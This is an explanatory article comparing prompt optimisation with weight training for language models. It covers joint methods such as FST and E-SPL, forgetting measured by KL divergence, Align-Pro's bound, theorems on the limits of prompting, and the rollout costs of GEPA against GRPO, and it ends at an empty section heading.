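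One experiment came closer to the kind of reward used in RLHF. The models answered open-ended medical questions, each with its own rubric, and GPT-4o mini judged which criteria each answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. After 500 steps, OLMo 3 7B scored 77.9% with FST and 74.6% with reinforcement learning. FST matched reinforcement learning's best score in 400 steps instead of 480, and on Qwen3 4B it did so in 120 instead of 200. These savings are smaller than on CodeIO or HoVer-hard, which the researchers attribute to the judge's noisier, more graded scores. GPT-4o mini supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the experiment does not show whether doctors or patients would prefer the answers.

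### Why the order matters

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether FST does better simply because it starts training with a good prompt. They ran GEPA once, froze the best prompt and then trained the weights, as mmGRPO does. On HoVer-hard this reached 18.7% after 300 steps, while FST reached 22.9%. Giving the initial prompt search as much budget as FST spends over the whole run did not improve the result (18.5%). On CodeIO, training with the frozen prompt reached 41.5%, almost the same as the 41.4% from reinforcement learning alone, and FST reached 43.7%. The optimised prompt had given the untrained model a large head start, but reinforcement learning alone eventually taught the model the same things.

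The researchers also tried the opposite order, running GEPA after reinforcement learning. On a separate set of HoVer-hard test questions, this raised the score from 16.4% with reinforcement learning alone to 19.3%, still below the 21.2% from FST.

FST adapts the prompt and weights to each other. When Tiwari and colleagues gave the FST weights a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the base model, accuracy on those questions fell from 21.2% to 17.9%. The effect was larger on CodeIO, where the FST weights scored 43.1% with their own prompt but 25.1% without it, below the 38.1% from reinforcement learning alone. A developer who lost the prompt, or had to replace it to suit another product, would have been better off with reinforcement learning alone.

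Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from joint updates with E-SPL, which gets information about prompts from rollouts that training needs anyway. At each step, it samples answers under three prompts and ranks the prompts by average reward. It uses the rankings to update each prompt's score in TrueSkill, a rating system for players in competitive games. A fixed copy of the original model then compares successful and failed attempts and edits the best prompt. Letting the model in training write the edits worked less well. The arbitrary constants in a learned reward model's scores would not affect E-SPL's rankings, just as they would not affect GEPA's selection rule.

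E-SPL scored 60.6% on AIME 2025 with verifiable rewards, compared with 58.1% for evolving the prompts first and training afterwards. This is weak evidence, because the competition has only 30 problems and the researchers ran most of their experiments once. Their result on a harder set of problems is stronger evidence. After training on past AIME questions, E-SPL averaged 44.8% on that set over three runs, while reinforcement learning with the same number of rollouts scored 39.2%.

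### Why drift can cause forgetting

Training a model for one task can damage its performance on others, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT. Tiwari and colleagues argue that FST reduces this risk because the prompt holds some of what the model would otherwise store in its weights. In their main experiments, FST matched the reward of reinforcement learning, with up to 70% less KL divergence from the base model. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 78%. On mathematics, where the prompt contributed little, there was no clear difference.

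They base the link between KL and forgetting on *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, either by imitating supplied answers or with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, imitation often caused substantial forgetting, while GRPO caused very little, even without a KL penalty.

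To find out why, the researchers used a network small enough to train many times. They first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then trained it further on only the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the original network on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the best measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for 58%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

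Reinforcement learning tends to keep KL low because it learns from the model's own answers. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $\pi_0(S)$ the probability that the original model gives one of them. For any new policy $\pi$ that always answers correctly,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log\pi_0(S).$$

Here $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$ is the original policy with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The first term on the right is zero when $\pi$ equals this policy, so no other perfect policy is closer to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with a right-or-wrong reward, policy gradient converges to the closest perfect policy the model can represent.

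In their digit task, any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. Suppose the network answers "4" 50% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Removing the wrong answers gives "4" 83% of the time and "8" 17% of the time, with a KL from the original network of $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51. Imitating a teacher who always writes "8" is just as accurate, but the KL is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30. When the researchers chose the labels to keep KL as low as possible, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on which answers a model learns to give, rather than on the training algorithm itself.

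The formula also suggests that a prompt could reduce how much the weights need to change. If a prompt raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 80%, the smallest possible KL from the prompted model would fall from 0.51 to 0.22. Tiwari and colleagues measured KL without the evolved prompt, so the calculation does not apply exactly to their results. Their measure also leaves out the prompt's own effect on the answers. A developer can undo that effect by deleting the prompt, but would also lose much of the improvement on the task.

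The theory is less useful for learned reward models. When the reward is either right or wrong, many answers can tie for best, and training can settle on those the model already favoured. A reward model's finely graded scores rarely tie, so maximising them could push the model towards a few unusual answers. RLHF developers therefore add an explicit KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they do not know why larger shifts disrupt earlier knowledge, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

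### Learning the next task

A heavily trained model can also lose its ability to learn new tasks, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on mathematics or physics with either FST or reinforcement learning, then trained each one on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model first trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step test, while the one first trained with FST learned almost as well as a model with no earlier training. The gap was smaller after physics, where the FST model scored 24.2% and the reinforcement learning model 19.9%.

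In another test, one continuous run switched from an easier version of HoVer to CodeIO and then to physics, with 200 steps on each. The researchers also tried several additions to ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on CodeIO.

| Method | CodeIO accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With some questions from earlier tasks mixed in | 19.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 20.2% |
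| With a new prompt from GEPA at each change of task | 34.2% |
| FST | 40.6% |

Every method stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy on HoVer, so forgetting did not explain the differences. Most of the advantage on CodeIO came from a prompt written for the new task, and the rest came from continuing to revise it. The KL penalty's failure suggests that staying close to the base model is not enough to preserve the ability to learn, although the penalty was small ($\beta=0.001$) and a stronger one might have worked better.

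The order of tasks also affected the results. When the researchers reversed it, FST had the higher average over the three tasks (53.1% against 48.8%), but reinforcement learning did better on HoVer, which now came last (49.0% against 45.6%). On a series of six simpler tasks, both methods learned every task, and FST scored 4.5 points higher on average at the end of each stage.

### Moving the prompt into the weights

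Context distillation removes the need to keep the prompt. It trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would have answered with one. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model, or student, answers the bare request and training compares its word choices with those of a teacher that also sees the prompt. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as an average over the $T$ tokens of the student's answer:

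$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(s_t\,\|\,g_t\big)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ and $g_t$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token at position $t$, given the answer so far. The expectation is over many requests and the student's own answers to them. The teacher can be a frozen copy of the same model.

In the moon example, the prompt about household objects raised the probability of the lamp answer from 10% to 60%. If we treat each answer as a single choice, the KL between student and teacher starts at about 0.55 and reaches zero when the student also gives the lamp answer 60% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.80 without any added prompt. But the loss doesn't include the reward, so training stops there, even though an answer that scores 1.2 is available.

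Tiwari and colleagues found this limit in practice. They replaced FST's reinforcement learning with distillation, using the model with an evolved prompt as the teacher. On HoVer, the student eventually did better than prompt optimisation alone, but it levelled off well below FST.

*P²O* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) combines distillation with a reward. It looks for mathematics questions that the model answers correctly at most once in six attempts. If all six attempts fail, they get the same reward and give GRPO no training signal. P²O therefore uses GEPA to find prompts that lead to some correct answers. It then applies the GRPO update as if the model had seen only the original question, which makes the successful reasoning more likely without the prompt. It skips tokens whose probability changes too much when the prompt is removed, because they can make training unstable.

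On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3 4B averaged 63.0% after P²O and 54.9% after GRPO with the same number of rollouts. With a different training set, P²O reached 64.7%, compared with 60.5% for the best GRPO run. When Lu and colleagues kept the prompt in place during the update, average accuracy without the prompt fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, below GRPO's 60.5%, because the model had come to rely on the prompt.

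People can read and correct a prompt, an advantage that distillation gives up. Zhang and colleagues found two mathematical rules in E-SPL's prompts that were useful but not always true, and wrote corrected versions. Such rules would be much harder to find and fix in the weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest distilling only principles that the model has come to follow routinely, and leave open which knowledge should stay in the prompt.

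### More settings and few tests with reward models

Joint training adds settings that a developer can get wrong. After 500 steps on CodeIO, reinforcement learning alone scored 39.65% and FST with its usual settings scored 42.84%. With GEPA's original settings, which keep one prompt and allow complete rewrites, FST scored 39.85%. A version with two prompts that compared each answer only with others from the same prompt scored 39.30%, slightly below reinforcement learning alone. On HoVer-hard, comparing answers this way made little difference, so the effect of a setting may depend on the task.

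The system also needs a model that can write useful edits, and Zhang and colleagues warn that weaker models may not be capable enough for E-SPL. But a stronger editor is not always better. P²O did better when the original Qwen model proposed the prompts than when the larger Kimi K2 did, perhaps because the student could learn more easily from reasoning close to its own.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of BetterTogether, E-SPL, P²O, mmGRPO and FST used a reward model trained on human preferences. The first three used verifiable rewards throughout, while mmGRPO and FST each included one task with an LLM judge. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that their BPO rewriter also helped models already trained with PPO and a learned reward model. But they trained the rewriter separately, so the result does not show what happens when prompt and weights adapt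 to each other.

A developer who tried FST with a learned reward model would have to score all eight answers against the user's original request, as with a rewriter. GEPA would get only numerical scores as feedback.

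## Can a better prompt do what weight training does?

Training weights and prompts together is worth the extra effort only if each can do something the other cannot. *Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for learned reward models. It compares a frozen model whose prompts are edited by an ideal rewriter with the same model after ideal RLHF, and seeks an upper bound on the reward lost by using the rewriter instead of RLHF.

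### The gap and the best rewriter

Write $\rho(p\mid x)$ for the rewriter's probability of each prompt and, as before, $q(y\mid p)$ for the frozen model's probability of each answer. Together they form the policy

$$\pi_\rho(y\mid x)=\sum_p \rho(p\mid x)\,q(y\mid p).$$

The benchmark is $\pi^*$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies the frozen model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The gap is the difference in expected reward, with every answer scored against the original request:

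$$\Delta(\rho)=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\rho).$$

This definition leaves out the KL penalty, although $\pi^*$ maximises reward minus that penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps $\pi^*$ close to the frozen model, which limits the reward $\pi^*$ can get. The gap can therefore be negative, meaning that the prompted model gets a higher reward than $\pi^*$.

Trivedi and colleagues look for the best rewriter under a penalty of its own, which charges a price $\lambda$ for moving away from a starting rewriter $\rho_0$. With $R(x,p)$ for the average score of the frozen model's answers to $p$, the quantity to maximise for one request is

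$$\sum_p\rho(p\mid x)\,R(x,p)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0).$$

This is the RLHF objective with prompts in place of answers, so the same rearrangement works. The expression equals $\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho^*)$, where

$$\rho^*(p\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho_0(p\mid x)\,e^{R(x,p)/\lambda}$$

and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Only the KL term depends on $\rho$, and it is smallest when $\rho=\rho^*$. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more the best rewriter concentrates on the highest-scoring prompts.

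### The best single prompt is the ceiling

A rewriter's expected reward on a request is a weighted average of $R(x,p)$ over the prompts it might write. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so

$$\sum_p\rho(p\mid x)\,R(x,p)\le\max_p R(x,p).$$

Varying the prompt for the same request helps a rewriter explore during training, but it doesn't raise the expected reward afterwards. Using one prompt for all requests can't achieve a higher expected reward than choosing the best prompt for each, and usually achieves a lower one, because the same wording has to suit every request.

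Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how to return a kettle. A vague apology gets a reward of 0, a correct summary of the returns policy gets 0.5, and a summary with the steps for this customer's order gets 1. The frozen model gives these answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, so the expected reward is 0.225. The best possible rewrite of the prompt changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. No rewriter can therefore raise the expected reward for this request above 0.45, although the model can already produce an answer with a reward of 1.

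Best-of-n can pass this ceiling because it chooses among finished answers. With four samples from the best rewrite, the chosen answer would score 0.87 on average. The ceiling also depends on what the prompt may contain. A rewriter that could look up the order might put the steps in the prompt, and the frozen model would only have to copy them.

### The winner depends on β

RLHF has no such ceiling below 1 here, but its optimum gets close to 1 only if $\beta$ is small.

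| Policy | Probability of answers worth 0, 0.5 and 1 | Expected reward | KL from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, original request | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Frozen model, best rewrite | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta=0.42$ | 0.26, 0.50, 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta=0.25$ | 0.10, 0.44, 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

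The prompt beats RLHF when the KL penalty strength $\beta$ is 1, loses when it is 0.25, and ties at about 0.48. A report that prompting matched RLHF therefore means little unless it also includes $\beta$.

The best rewrite also wins at $\beta=1$ only because the comparison ignores that penalty. With the penalty included, the RLHF optimum scores 0.27, the unprompted model 0.225 and the best rewrite 0.12. A developer who really wanted to penalise movement that heavily would prefer to leave the request unchanged.

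A fairer comparison gives both policies the same KL divergence. At 0.33, the RLHF optimum earns 0.49 and the prompt 0.45. This ordering holds in general. Suppose a prompted policy has divergence $K$, and choose $\beta$ so that $\pi^*$ has divergence $K$ too. Since $\pi^*$ maximises reward minus penalty over all policies,

$$J(\pi^*)-\beta K\ge J(\pi_\rho)-\beta K,$$

and the penalties cancel. On a graph of reward against KL, no prompt can lie above the RLHF optimum. A real training run can fall well below that line, though, because it only approaches $\pi^*$ by sampling.

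The KL penalty partly protects the model's other abilities. A prompt puts those abilities at less risk because it can be removed, so comparing prompting with fine-tuning at equal KL is not right for every decision.

### What the bound proves

The main theorem in *Align-Pro* puts an upper limit on the gap. It uses the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$. For the best rewriter,

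$$\begin{aligned}\Delta(\rho^*)\le{}& r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x),q(\cdot\mid x))\big]\\&+r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,p\sim\rho_0}\big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}(q(\cdot\mid x),q(\cdot\mid p))\big]\\&-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_0)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The proof splits the gap into three steps, going from the RLHF model to the frozen model, then to the frozen model with the starting rewriter, and finally to the frozen model with the best rewriter:

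$$\Delta(\rho^*)=\big[J(\pi^*)-J(q)\big]+\big[J(q)-J(\pi_{\rho_0})\big]+\big[J(\pi_{\rho_0})-J(\pi_{\rho^*})\big].$$

Each of the first two brackets compares the average reward under two distributions of answers. If the distributions differ by a total variation distance of $d$, the averages can differ by at most $r_{\max}d$, which gives the first two lines of the bound. The last bracket uses the fact that $\rho^*$ is optimal. It must do at least as well as $\rho_0$ after paying its penalty, and $\rho_0$ pays none, so

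$$J(\pi_{\rho^*})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_0)\big]\ge J(\pi_{\rho_0}).$$

Rearranging this gives the last line.

The kettle example shows how loose the result can be. Suppose $\beta=0.25$, $\lambda=0.1$, and the starting rewriter leaves the question unchanged half the time and produces the best rewrite the other half.

| Loss of reward in going from | True value | Limit in the bound |
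|---|---|---|
| RLHF model to frozen model | 0.455 | 0.499 |
| Frozen model to starting rewriter | −0.113 | 0.125 |
| Starting rewriter to best rewriter | −0.091 | −0.038 |
| Total | 0.251 | 0.586 |

Much of the slack in the bound comes from the middle step. The starting rewriter improves the answers, but total variation distance measures only how much they changed, so the bound counts the improvement as a possible loss.

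Trivedi and colleagues read the theorem more hopefully. They suggest that a KL budget of $(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)/\lambda$ for the rewriter, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the two distances, "can be sufficient to achieve performance similar to RLHF". The budget should also include the factor $r_{\max}$. With that correction the bound is zero, so a best rewriter that moved that far would match RLHF. But a developer cannot set the distance directly, because the rewards, the starting rewriter and $\lambda$ together determine how far $\rho^*$ moves. The inequality above shows that $\lambda$ times this distance is never more than the reward the rewriter gains. In the example, this product would have to reach about 0.62 to bring the bound to zero. No value of $\lambda$ raises it above 0.04, because a large $\lambda$ keeps the rewriter from moving and a small one shrinks the product.

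A positive upper bound on RLHF's advantage over prompting cannot show that prompting matches RLHF, because the gap could be as large as the bound. The bound can also be positive when prompting does better than RLHF. At $\beta=1$, the bound is 0.23, while the true gap is −0.11.

Showing that prompting must fall short would take a lower bound, which Trivedi and colleagues leave to future work. The best-prompt ceiling supplies a simple one. For every rewriter,

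$$\Delta(\rho)\ge J(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_p R(x,p)\big].$$

In the example this is 0.23 at $\beta=0.25$. For a real model, nobody can check every possible prompt to find the maximum.

### Align-Pro's experiments

Trivedi and colleagues used a learned reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, which makes their experiments unusually relevant to RLHF. They trained two small prompt rewriters, Phi-3.5-Instruct and Qwen2.5 1.5B, with PPO. The frozen models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B according to the results, though the description of the set-up lists Llama twice. On requests from three public datasets, the rewriters raised the frozen model's average reward close to that of an RLHF-trained model.

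GPT-4 also compared 100 pairs of answers for each combination. The table shows wins and losses for the rewriter.

| Rewriter and frozen model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B | 60–24 | 46–37 | 63–26 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B | 65–23 | 67–23 | 63–30 |
| Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5 7B | 59–27 | 58–27 | 46–46 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | 56–30 | 59–25 | 59–27 |

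Every comparison was against the untuned model, not the RLHF one, so the win rates don't show whether prompting matches RLHF. They do show a consistent benefit from rewriting, with leads too large to put down to chance in ten of the twelve comparisons. The other two were a 46–46 tie and a 46–37 result, which is too close to distinguish from a tie with a sample of 100.

One published example raises a doubt about the baseline. The untuned model's answer to a question about heart surgery opens by offering "a detailed, refined version of the text" for another language model. The rewriters had instructions to rephrase the user's text for another language model, so the untuned model may have received them too, which would have made it easier to beat. GPT-4 also marked that answer down because it stopped before reaching the disadvantages of the surgery.

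The comparison with RLHF is based on average reward-model scores. The researchers took the learning rate from a tutorial on training GPT-2 to write positive reviews and did no further tuning, so RLHF might have scored higher with better tuning.

The rewritten prompts also produced the lowest variance in reward, which Trivedi and colleagues describe as a sign of reliable answers, though they note that the answers were less diverse. Low variance is useful when a product returns a single answer, but it leaves best-of-n with less variation to select from.

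### What a prompt cannot change inside a transformer

The mathematics in *Align-Pro* does not show which answers a prompt can draw out of a model. Other researchers have studied this by looking inside the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. For each token, a transformer's attention layers assign weights to the tokens before it and take a weighted average of what they contain.

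Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show that text placed in front of the input has a limited effect on this process. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and suppose a one-token prefix takes a share $a_i$ of token $i$'s attention. The new weights and the new output are

$$A'_{ij}=(1-a_i)A_{ij},\qquad t'_i=(1-a_i)\,t_i+a_i v,$$

where $t_i$ is the old output and $v$ depends only on the prefix. If a word gave 60% of its attention to one earlier word and 40% to another, a prefix that takes half would leave them with 30% and 20%. The ratio stays at three to two. Training the weights can reverse it.

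Soft prompts and prefix-tuning can do everything a text prompt can and more, but the same limit applies to them. A soft prompt is a list of numbers that a developer tunes directly instead of choosing words, and prefix-tuning adds such lists at every layer of the model.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers. One learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Training all its weights to sort in descending order reached 85%, but tuning a prefix for that task reached 0%. Another model had learned four tasks and picked among them at random, because nothing in the input indicated which one to do. A prefix could make it do any of the four, with 90% to 98% accuracy. With a prefix, a larger model could combine two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on a task that required counting how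 often each digit appeared. In a smaller model, LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few parameters.

These results suggest that prompts can select and combine a model's existing skills but may not teach it new ones. The mathematical limit is strict only within a layer, though, because a prefix changes what the first layer passes on, which can alter attention in the next. Petrov and colleagues also caution that they mostly studied toy problems. They expected that examples in a prompt would not teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen. Asawa and colleagues later improved translation from Kalamang, which has very little written material, by adding advice to the prompt. This shows that text can help with a task far from most of a model's training,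 but it does not refute the prediction, since the models could already translate some Kalamang.

### Proofs that prompts can do almost anything

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. Petrov and colleagues themselves later proved that some transformers can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another when given a suitable prefix. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), one attention head is enough for this, although the number of layers grows with the length of the sequence.

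The two sets of results are consistent because these proofs construct a transformer for the purpose, with weights that can carry out whatever program the prompt supplies. A developer using prompts to improve an existing chatbot has to work with the weights it already has. For a fixed single-layer transformer, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows under mild assumptions how to build a dataset of two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make the model reproduce exactly.

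Hsu and Lai (2026) give a stronger reply in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, because their network needs no special construction. With the right soft prompt, a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function. They design the prompt so that the layer imitates kernel regression, a classical method that predicts a value by averaging known values at similar points. The prompt must then contain the information about the function, and greater accuracy requires a longer prompt, larger numbers in it or a wider network.

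API customers can usually send only text, which is much more restrictive than sending soft tokens. Petrov and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens. There are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, but a one-token text prompt can select at most three of them. In a specially built transformer, a single soft token could select any of the 27.

### Prompting as evidence about the task

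Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain the limits of prompting without reference to attention. A well-trained predictor behaves as if it were inferring which of its training tasks it faces, using the prompt as evidence. Prompting can therefore work perfectly when the target task is one of those.

The experiments used small networks trained to predict coin flips, with a new coin of random bias for every sequence. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal prediction for the next flip is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. To prepare such a model for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a developer could begin the sequence with three tails, which gives a prediction of exactly 1/5. But three flips are little evidence of the bias, so the next few flips would change the prediction too much. A made-up history of 98 flips with 19 heads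 also gives 20%, and the next few flips would barely change it. In the experiments, no text prompt of six flips made the model predict as well as possible, but a soft prompt of the same length did.

The researchers then changed the target to an even mix of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. A good predictor should start undecided between them and settle on one after a few flips. No prompt achieved this, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors, while full weight training and LoRA both did. Adding more flips to the prompt can only narrow the model's estimate around a single bias. For example, an equal number of heads and tails would point to a fair coin, which is neither of the two.

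Language models can avoid this problem because a prompt can state that there are two coins. Genewein and colleagues show that a predictor that can treat its prompt as a program can be prompted to match any such mixture. They also consider Solomonoff's universal predictor, a theoretical learner that takes every computable process into account. A prompt can steer it towards any computable distribution, but the prompt might have to be extremely long. Today's language models are somewhere between the coin predictor and this ideal. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to a model whose training data cover so much.

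They also point out that models sometimes generalise more flexibly from information in a prompt than from the same information learned through their weights. A prompt could therefore do better on new cases than training does, even if trained weights could in principle represent everything the prompt does.

### How long a text prompt has to be

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers by text prompts of practical length. Practical here means that the prompt's length grows no faster than a power of the answers' length. This limit matters less when a reward model scores the answers, because a high score rarely requires one exact text. For example, many different explanations of how to return a kettle would score highly.

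They also found that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt has little effect on the average probability of each token, because its influence fades as the answer grows. When the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the model can give nearly the same answer to any question of the same length that ends in the same token. A prompt whose length is roughly proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

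The theorem about short prompts is compatible with the fact that "Answer in French" can determine the language of a whole essay. The instruction mainly changes the first few words, and once those are in French, the model would probably continue in French without it. The theorem about long prompts applies only beyond a length that depends on the model, and Yu and colleagues do not calculate that length for any commercial system.

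### What a method can express and what its search finds

All these theorems concern the best prompt that exists. Wahi separates the policies a method can represent from those its optimiser finds, which explains how prompting can outperform weight training in an experiment even if weights can represent more policies. If every policy that a prompt can produce can also be produced by some setting of the weights, the best weights are at least as good as the best prompt. Wahi notes that this condition has to be established for the specific model and training method. It is plausible for full training of a large model, but less certain for a small LoRA adapter.

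Even where it holds, training may not find those weights, because it rarely samples answers that the frozen model rarely gives. Suppose the steps for the kettle customer's order appeared in one of every ten thousand answers. A prompt search might still try "include the steps for this customer's order" in its first round and make them common. Prompt search would then give the better result, even though it can reach fewer policies. For the same reason, the ceilings that Tiwari and colleagues fitted to their training runs are not limits on what the weights could express.

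A failed prompt search is just as inconclusive. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best text prompt of practical length is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in general, so this result does not favour training. Both methods rely on searches that often work well but are not guaranteed to find the best solution.

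Very different searches that end at the same score are more informative. For example, PRewrite's trained rewriter and Promptbreeder's search scored almost the same on school mathematics with PaLM 2-L, which is some evidence that both were near the limit of what a shared instruction could do for that model. If weight training with the same data and reward then scored much higher, the most likely explanation would be that the task needed something a shared instruction could not supply.

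## How many samples does each need, and what does each cost?

Few developers can afford to search until they find the best possible prompt or weights, so the better method in practice depends partly on how many rollouts each gets and what they cost.

### GEPA against GRPO

In the best-known comparison, Agrawal and colleagues applied the prompt-search method GEPA and the weight-training method GRPO to Qwen3 8B on six tasks. Qwen3 8B also read the failed attempts and wrote GEPA's new prompts, so GEPA had no help from a stronger model. An LLM judge scored the privacy task, PUPA, the other five tasks had verifiable rewards, and none of the six used a learned reward model.

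| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (hiding private information) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
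| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task. GEPA finished about 6 points ahead on average with roughly a sixth as many.

Nearly all of that lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer; on the other four tasks, GEPA led by an average of only 0.65 points. HotpotQA and HoVer both require a system to search for documents it has not yet found, which is easy to explain in a prompt. GEPA's feedback on these tasks also listed the missing documents, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO beat GEPA by 6 points on AIME, but that is a difference of only nine correct answers over five attempts at each of 30 problems.

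The paper's headline claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. This figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Nobody could have known at that point that the search would find nothing better, and it continued to 3,593. When whole searches are counted, GEPA used 3.4 to 13 times fewer rollouts.

GEPA used most of its rollouts to choose between prompts. Testing a revision takes six rollouts, but scoring a successful one on the whole selection set takes another 300 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA budget was therefore enough to score at most 22 prompts in full. Not counting these selection rollouts, GEPA needed between 79 and 737 rollouts to reach its best prompts. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts equal 500 training steps of 48 answers each, so the total appears to exclude the validation checks it ran every 20 steps. On a task with 300 validation examples,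 those checks would add 7,500 rollouts.

Rollout counts also exclude reflection calls. GEPA made 17 to 90 of these per task with Qwen3 8B. Each call processes several complete attempts, but there are so few calls that they add little to the total.

### Was GRPO at its best?

GRPO had very little training data. The training sets had 150 questions or fewer, and GRPO used four questions at each step, so over 500 steps it went through the HotpotQA set about 13 times and the 45 AIME problems about 44 times. *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, trained on about 144,000 questions. GEPA had the same small sets, so its comparison with GRPO is fair for a developer with only 150 labelled examples, but it is weaker evidence about what GRPO can do with plenty of data.

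GRPO may also have made few weight updates. According to the paper, it accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If the training run's 500 steps are counted the same way, the weights changed only 25 times.

GRPO also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. To check whether this limited GRPO's performance, Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer, using eight GPUs. GEPA's advantage was about the same, so LoRA is unlikely to explain the HoVer result, though they did not repeat this check on the other tasks. They also tried several learning rates and other settings for GRPO by hand.

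On IFBench, GRPO scored lower than the model it started from. The test uses kinds of instruction that aren't in the training data, so a method can improve in training and still do worse on the test. The same happened with prompt search, where a variant of GEPA that combines parts of two successful prompts scored 28.23 on IFBench, more than 8 points below the starting prompt.

Dumitrescu and colleagues later ran GEPA on newer models and found a similar pattern across tasks. With Qwen3.5 9B, it raised HotpotQA from 60.2% to 69.7% and HoVer from 36.9% to 57.3%, but lowered AIME from 63.0% to 60.7%. AIME also fell slightly with a 122-billion-parameter model. Prompts can still help with competition mathematics, since the team's own method, ReAPO, which revises a single prompt, raised AIME by 9 points on the smaller model and 4 on the larger one.

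### When training overtakes prompting

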